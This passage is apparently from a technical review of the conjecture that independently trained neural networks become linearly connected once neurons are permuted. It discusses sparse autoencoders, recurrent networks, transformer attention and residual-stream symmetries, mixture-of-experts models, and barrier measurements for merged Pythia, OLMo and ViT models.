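Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reproduce another model's internal activations using only a few hidden neurons at a time. Researchers treat each of these neurons as a feature that may have a meaning people can understand. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained autoencoders from different seeds and paired their neurons with the Hungarian algorithm, as activation matching does. On activations from Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8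 billion weights, autoencoders trained from two seeds shared only 30% of their features.

The conjecture could still hold for wider networks, even though the shared fraction tended to be higher for smaller autoencoders. These autoencoders take inputs with thousands of dimensions, and the theorems for one hidden layer require enormous widths for such inputs. The teacher-student model of Zhan and colleagues also predicts that the share of matched neurons first falls with width and then rises, so the larger autoencoders could still be in the range where it falls.

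Requiring one-to-one pairs doesn't seem to cause the mismatch. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) let several features in one autoencoder match the same feature in another, and got nearly the same set of matched features as with the Hungarian algorithm's one-to-one matching (98% overlap). As its title indicates, individual features vary with the seed, while the subspaces they span recur. Ainsworth and colleagues similarly suggested that a neuron in one network may correspond to a mixture of neurons in another, in which case no permutation would match the networks exactly.

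Unmatched features don't show that there is a loss barrier between two autoencoders. Averaging two aligned autoencoders and measuring how well the result reproduces the activations would test the conjecture much more directly than counting shared features.

Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, can also reach different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) trained networks with identical settings on several tasks. The networks gave the same outputs on the training inputs but fell into a handful of classes with qualitatively different dynamics. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms also developed different internal structures depending on their starting weights, although some features recurred across runs.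 Reordering neurons can't turn one kind of dynamics into another, so these results count against the idea that all solutions are reordered copies. They don't show whether loss barriers remain between the solutions after alignment.

### How many exceptions "most" allows

The informal conjecture is about most SGD solutions, so a rare exception, such as the outlier among the 48 CoLA networks, doesn't refute it. The 12 MNLI networks are harder to dismiss because they are a substantial minority and are connected to one another. Even if no permutation connected them to the other 88% of the runs, that 88% would still be "most" of the runs. Whether 88% also counts as the "high probability" in the formal version is a matter of interpretation.

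Moderately common exceptions affect a larger share of pairs than of runs. If a share $p$ of runs belongs to a second group that can't connect to the first, a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of random pairs has a barrier. With $p = 0.12$, this is 21%. If the two groups were equally common, half of all pairs would have a barrier, and no set of mutually connectable solutions could contain most runs, so it would no longer help to treat one group as an exception.

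The formal conjecture also allows the required width to be as large as needed to make exceptions rare. The useful experiment would be to train many networks at several widths, search for permutations using the loss, and check whether the smaller group shrinks as width increases. If its share stayed the same at every width, that would be a serious problem for the conjecture, but if the group disappeared, it would be an effect of limited width.

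Such a test needs many runs. If 12% of solutions belonged to a separate group, an experiment with three independent pairs of networks would miss the split about half the time. Small experiments with image classifiers could therefore find low barriers between every pair even if a sizeable minority of runs reached a different kind of solution.

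## Transformers and mixture-of-experts models

Most of the evidence so far comes from MLPs and convolutional image classifiers, but most large models are now transformers. Reordering neurons is only one of several ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its function. A search restricted to permutations may therefore leave a loss barrier even between two transformers that compute the same function.

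### The extra symmetries of a transformer

A transformer splits a text or image into pieces called tokens and represents each one by a list of $d$ numbers. Every layer takes these lists as input and adds its results to them, so they form a shared channel from input to output, called the residual stream. Each layer has a feed-forward part and an attention part. The feed-forward part is an MLP with one hidden layer, whose neurons can be reordered as in any MLP. The attention part moves information between tokens, using several heads whose outputs are added together.

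If the rows of $X$ are the tokens' lists, one head computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) X W_V W_O.$$

The expression inside the softmax scores every pair of tokens, and the softmax turns each token's scores into shares that sum to 1. The shares determine how much of every other token's content, $XW_VW_O$, the head passes on. The query weights $W_Q$ and key weights $W_K$ map the tokens into a smaller space with $d_h$ dimensions, often 64 or 128.

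The order of the heads doesn't matter, because the layer adds them up. There is also a great deal of freedom within each head, because the scores depend only on the product $W_QW_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

Replacing $W_V$ with $W_VM$ and $W_O$ with $M^{-1}W_O$ likewise leaves the head's output unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$. Permutation matrices are invertible, so reordering a head's internal dimensions is a special case. But with $d_h = 64$, the permutations are isolated points in a 4,096-dimensional space of invertible matrices.

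A head with two internal dimensions shows why this matters for averaging. Suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity matrix $I$ in one network and both $-I$ in another. Their product is $I in both networks, so the heads are equivalent. But at the midpoint both matrices are zero, and the head gives every pair of tokens the same score. Swapping the two dimensions of the second head helps only partly, because the averaged head then responds to one direction of the input and ignores the other. Choosing $M=-I$ removes the problem by making the second head's matrices equal to the first's.

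Saleh Ashkboos and colleagues observed in 2024 that one can also rotate a transformer's whole residual stream without changing the network's output, provided that every layer undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream and writes its results in the rotated coordinates. This works with RMSNorm, the step in many transformers that divides each token's list of numbers by its root-mean-square size. Rotating a list doesn't change its size, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. The normalization's learned scale factors would interfere with the rotation, but one can fold them into the next layer's weights. Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, but one can rewrite it as RMSNorm by moving that subtraction into the neighbouring weights. Rotation wouldn't work in the hidden layer of an MLP, where ReLU treats each coordinate separately.

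All layers share the residual stream, so they must share its rotation. With $d=768$, this rotation has 294,528 free parameters. If only permutations are allowed, all layers must use the same reordering of the 768 coordinates.

### Permutations lower the barrier but don't remove it

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, used permutations to align five copies of BERT pretrained from different random seeds. They ran each pair of networks on 100,000 sentences from books and matched features whose responses correlated. For attention, they found the best internal reordering for every pair of heads, then used the resulting scores to decide which heads to match. They measured the barriers on Wikipedia text, using BERT's training task of filling in hidden words. The table gives averages over all ten pairs of networks.

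| What they reordered | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.95 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 4.31 |
| Feed-forward neurons and dimensions within heads | 4.13 |
| Feed-forward neurons, dimensions within heads, and heads | 3.71 |
| Residual stream only | 7.34 to 7.58 |

Each extra permutation in the feed-forward and attention parts lowered the barrier, but three quarters of it remained. The matched features had an average correlation of at most 0.3, compared with the 0.4 that Jordan and colleagues found typical of image classifiers.

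For the residual stream, a permutation fitted to the data did much worse than leaving the coordinates in their original order. This is odd, because the coordinates of independently trained networks have no natural order, so leaving them alone amounts to choosing a random permutation. The result suggests that matching correlated responses was the wrong objective for the stream, but it gives little evidence about whether a good permutation exists.

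Verma and Elbayad also fine-tuned the five networks on eight language tasks. Alignment lowered the barrier on six and raised it on the other two.

### Rotating the residual stream

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found the first zero barriers between independently trained transformers. They sort symmetries into four nested classes: permutations, "semi-permutations" (which can also split a neuron or head into several parts), rotations and reflections, and general invertible maps. They searched only for permutations of feed-forward neurons and heads, and for a rotation or reflection of the residual stream. They compared heads using the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, but didn't search for a matrix $M$ within each head.

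They began with a version of weight matching that chooses the rotation in closed form. Their "learned matching" then adjusted the transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss of the averaged network at random positions in the middle fifth of the line. The barrier disappeared within one or two passes through the data when learned matching started from weight matching, but remained even after 15 passes when it did not.

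The networks were small, with six layers each. The image transformers had about 3 million weights and were trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The language models were reduced versions of GPT-2 with roughly 45 million weights, trained on a collection of books. The table gives the barriers in test loss.

| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching, permutations only | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
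| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows show the effect of the rotation alone. Permutations removed most of the barrier, and the rotation removed the remainder for images and about three quarters of it for text. The zero barriers are convincing because the researchers fitted the transformations on training images and measured the loss on test images.

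Learned matching barely changed the permutations from weight matching and mainly improved the rotation. Theus and colleagues also found that the angles by which the initial rotation turned different directions were spread evenly around the circle, and concluded that weight matching introduces largely arbitrary rotations. A large random permutation also has evenly spread angles, so this pattern doesn't show that a rotation was needed. The comparison with learned permutations is better evidence that it was, but it depends on how good the permutation search was.

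"Soft" permutations, which map one neuron to a mixture of several, often improved the midpoint but changed the function of the network being aligned. A low barrier obtained this way wouldn't support the conjecture, because one endpoint would no longer be the original solution.

### Changing the basis within each head

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* left out the matrix $M$, but *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses it for alignment. The second paper restricts $M$ to rotations, so the best match has a closed-form solution, and reports that this improves the merging of trained networks.

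Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out exactly which weight changes preserve the function of an attention layer. These changes depend on how the transformer represents token order. Older designs add a position signal to each token's list of numbers before attention. These designs have the symmetries described above, and earlier work had shown that they have no others, apart from special cases such as two identical heads.

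Many recent language models instead use rotary encodings, which place a rotation $R$ between the queries and keys. It depends on the distance between the two tokens, and the score uses $W_QRW_K^\top$. Inserting $M$ now gives

$$W_Q\,M R M^{-1}\,W_K^\top,$$

which is unchanged only if $MR=RM$. The rotation turns the head's dimensions in pairs, each at its own speed, so $M$ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. With 64 dimensions, this leaves 64 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. It also rules out every reordering of the query and key dimensions, since each pair's speed sets it apart from the others. The value and output weights keep their full freedom. Tran and colleagues proved that, again apart from special cases, these changes and the reordering of heads are the only ones that preserve the layer's function.

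Their alignment method pairs the heads by comparing the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, then finds the best allowed matrices within each pair. To test it, they took a trained transformer, replaced some of its weights with new random ones, and trained only those weights. Repeating this with different seeds gave networks that shared everything else. In six-layer transformers with a new first attention layer, they measured how much of the original barrier each step left:

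- reordering the heads alone left 62% to 91%
- adding a rotation or reflection within each head left 10% to 16%
- using all the allowed matrices left 7% to 12%

Most of the barrier in these networks therefore came from the choice of basis within heads. The comparison makes permutations look somewhat less effective than they are, because it doesn't include reordering the dimensions within each head.

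Networks that share most of their weights are much easier to connect than the independently trained networks in the conjecture. Tran and colleagues found that networks were connected when they replaced the first attention layer or all the attention layers. Replacing the first complete transformer layer also worked, except on ImageNet. When they retrained all the layers, the networks were connected only on small datasets. They found no connection on ImageNet or on three large text datasets (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and One Billion Word), even after trying many head orders and seeds.

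They suggest that the loss landscape may become too complex at larger scales, but acknowledge that they can't prove their alignment is the best one. Their method matches weights without checking the loss, and it doesn't rotate the residual stream, the step that removed the last of the barrier for Theus and colleagues. The failures are therefore better evidence about this kind of search than about the landscape.

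### Reordering experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a single feed-forward block with several small networks called experts. A gate scores each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights for combining the experts' outputs. The dense version uses every expert, while the sparse version uses only the few highest-scoring experts.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, identified two symmetries of this design. Reordering the experts leaves the output unchanged, as long as each keeps its own gate weights, and so does adding the same amount to every expert's score. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give the same shares as scores of 5 and 4, about 73% and 27%. They proved that the gate has no other symmetries, under mild conditions for dense gates and stronger ones for sparse gates. They treat the experts as black boxes,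 so reordering the neurons within each expert is a further symmetry.

They observed that permutations alone are enough to connect mixture-of-experts models, and used this to build a weight matching algorithm. They report that the algorithm finds linear connectivity between independently trained models with dense gates, sparse gates, or some experts that are always active, on image and text datasets of various sizes.

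The extra symmetry of the gate causes no trouble because the scores are linear in the gate's weights. If one network's scores are all shifted by the same amount, the averaged network's scores are all shifted by a fraction of that amount, which also leaves the softmax output unchanged. In attention, however, two matrices multiply each other, and a mismatch between their bases weakens the product.

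Sparse gates pose another difficulty. Each expert is trained only on the inputs that the gate sends to it, so its behaviour on other inputs is arbitrary. Interpolating linearly between two models shifts the boundaries between experts, and some inputs may reach an expert that never learned to handle them. The reported connectivity suggests that this has little effect on the loss in the models tested.

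For the expert layers, these results support the original conjecture, which allows only permutations. They don't settle it for a complete transformer, whose attention layers and residual stream also have continuous symmetries.

### The largest language models tested

Li and Shen (2026) ran the largest tests so far in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They used pairs of publicly available models instead of training their own. Their method rotates and rescales the residual stream and applies invertible matrices within each head. Weight matching sets the permutations of heads and feed-forward neurons, and gradient descent then adjusts the other transformations to lower the loss at random points on the line between the two models.

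Earlier methods transformed only one of the two networks. Transforming both lowered the barrier for the 160-million-weight Pythia language model from 0.27 to 0.18, even though it adds no real freedom, because any pair of transformations is provably equivalent to a single transformation of one network. The one-sided search had therefore missed a better solution that was available to it, as searches over permutations often do.

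The table gives their results on WikiText. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely next tokens.

| Model | Barrier, unaligned | Barrier, aligned | Perplexity of the two models | Highest perplexity on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.3 and 64.7 | 82.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.7 and 17.6 | 22.3 |
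| HF-1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.7 and 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.2 and 13.0 | 15.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.8 and 11.6 | 51.8 |

The two versions of Pythia-6.9B, with 6.9 billion weights each, are the largest independently trained language models with a reported barrier this low. OLMo-7B is slightly larger, but its barrier is too high for the models to count as connected. Li and Shen call the result for Pythia-160M "near-zero" and the larger models' barriers small, though the barrier for Pythia-6.9B is as low as the one for Pythia-160M.

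In both the Pythia and HF-1.8B pairs, the two models were also trained on different data. One Pythia model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a copy of the Pile with duplicates removed. The HF-1.8B models were trained on two different collections. The conjecture concerns networks trained in the same way, so these pairs are a harder test of it, and the higher barrier for HF-1.8B is only weak evidence against it. The two OLMo-7B models were trained on the same collection, so different data can't explain their high barrier.

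A more serious problem is that the researchers trained the transformations on one part of WikiText and measured the barrier on another, while the two original models had no such tuning. One tenth of the way from one Pythia-6.9B model to the other, perplexity drops from 13.2 to 9.7, then rises to 15.7 at the midpoint and falls to 9.8 near the other end. The transformations can't change the endpoints' functions, so the low values near the ends probably come from adapting the blended networks to WikiText. For this model, the transformations have up to about 42 million adjustable numbers, which is ample for such adaptation.

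The usual barrier looks too favourable because it compares the midpoint with the untuned endpoints. The convexity gap, a measure used by Juneja and colleagues, is the highest barrier on any segment of the line. It is about 0.48 for Pythia-6.9B, whose usual barrier is 0.18, and about 0.58 for Pythia-160M. By this measure, both lines still have a clear hump in the middle.

The merged models also did much worse than the originals on other tasks. On a science quiz, the original Pythia-1B answered 83.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.4% for the model merged with alignment and 35.5% for the one merged without it. On a test of physical common sense with two options per question, alignment raised the merged model's accuracy only from 54.4% to 56.4%, while the original scored 71.0%.

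Li and Shen found a similar result for image transformers. They aligned two versions of ViT-Large, with ImageNet accuracies of 85.8% and 83.0%. Accuracy on the line between them never fell below 69.4%, whereas without alignment it fell to nearly zero. The remaining drop of about 15 points is still far above the 2-point cutoff that Frankle and colleagues used.

Weight matching alone barely changed the barrier for these models, even with the wider set of symmetries. For ViT-Large, the barrier was 6.47 before matching and 6.48 after. Weight matching worked well on the small transformers that Theus and colleagues tested, but evidently it doesn't on large pretrained ones.

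### What the wider symmetries mean for the conjecture

Some researchers now state the conjecture more broadly than it was first proposed. In their study of attention, Tran and colleagues describe it as the view that SGD solutions form an approximately convex set "once symmetries are accounted for". In November 2026, Ito and colleagues still described it as a claim about permutations. The difference is small for an MLP but matters a great deal for a transformer.

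The broader claim is weaker than the Entezari conjecture because it allows other transformations as well as permutations. If permutations were enough to connect two transformers, the broader claim would also hold, but connecting them with rotations doesn't show that permutations alone would have worked. The results of Theus and colleagues therefore support a generalization of the conjecture but don't confirm the original.

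There is a good reason to generalize it. Entezari and colleagues could set rescaling aside because SGD tends to settle on balanced weights. Rotations are different. Within a head, weight decay penalizes

$$\lVert W_QM\rVert^2 + \lVert W_KM^{-\top}\rVert^2,$$

which discourages very uneven choices of $M$ but has the same value for every rotation. With Gaussian starting weights and plain SGD, rotating a head's starting weights simply rotates the entire training run. All rotated versions of a solution are then equally likely, just as all its reorderings are, and training gives no reason to expect two networks to agree on a rotation.

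Reordering neurons usually can't undo a rotation. If a head with 64 internal dimensions is randomly rotated, the best reordering typically leaves its weights with a cosine similarity to the original of less than 0.3, and the similarity is even lower for wider heads. Low similarity doesn't prove that a barrier remains, since some aligned image classifiers connect at even lower values. But the usual argument that greater width makes neurons easier to match doesn't apply here. The reasoning about rotations is also less exact for Adam, the optimizer that most transformers use, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so doesn't treat all rotations alike.

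Nobody has refuted the conjecture by showing that permutations are insufficient. The barrier of 0.45 that remained between small image transformers came from an approximate search at a single width. Verma and Elbayad list the effect of width as an open question. A fair test would train transformers at several widths and optimize only permutations, including those within heads, on the loss. If the remaining barrier stopped shrinking as width grew, while the barrier after rotation stayed at zero, permutations would very likely be the wrong set of symmetries for transformers.

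The broader conjecture needs stricter tests than the original because a continuous transformation can be fitted to data in ways that a reordering can't. Researchers should measure loss on text unrelated to the text used for alignment, and compare the loss along the line between the models with the loss of endpoints that have had similar tuning. The transformer experiments also align only pairs of models, so they support weak connectivity at most. The three-network test that Sharma and colleagues used on image classifiers would be a first check for stronger forms of connectivity.
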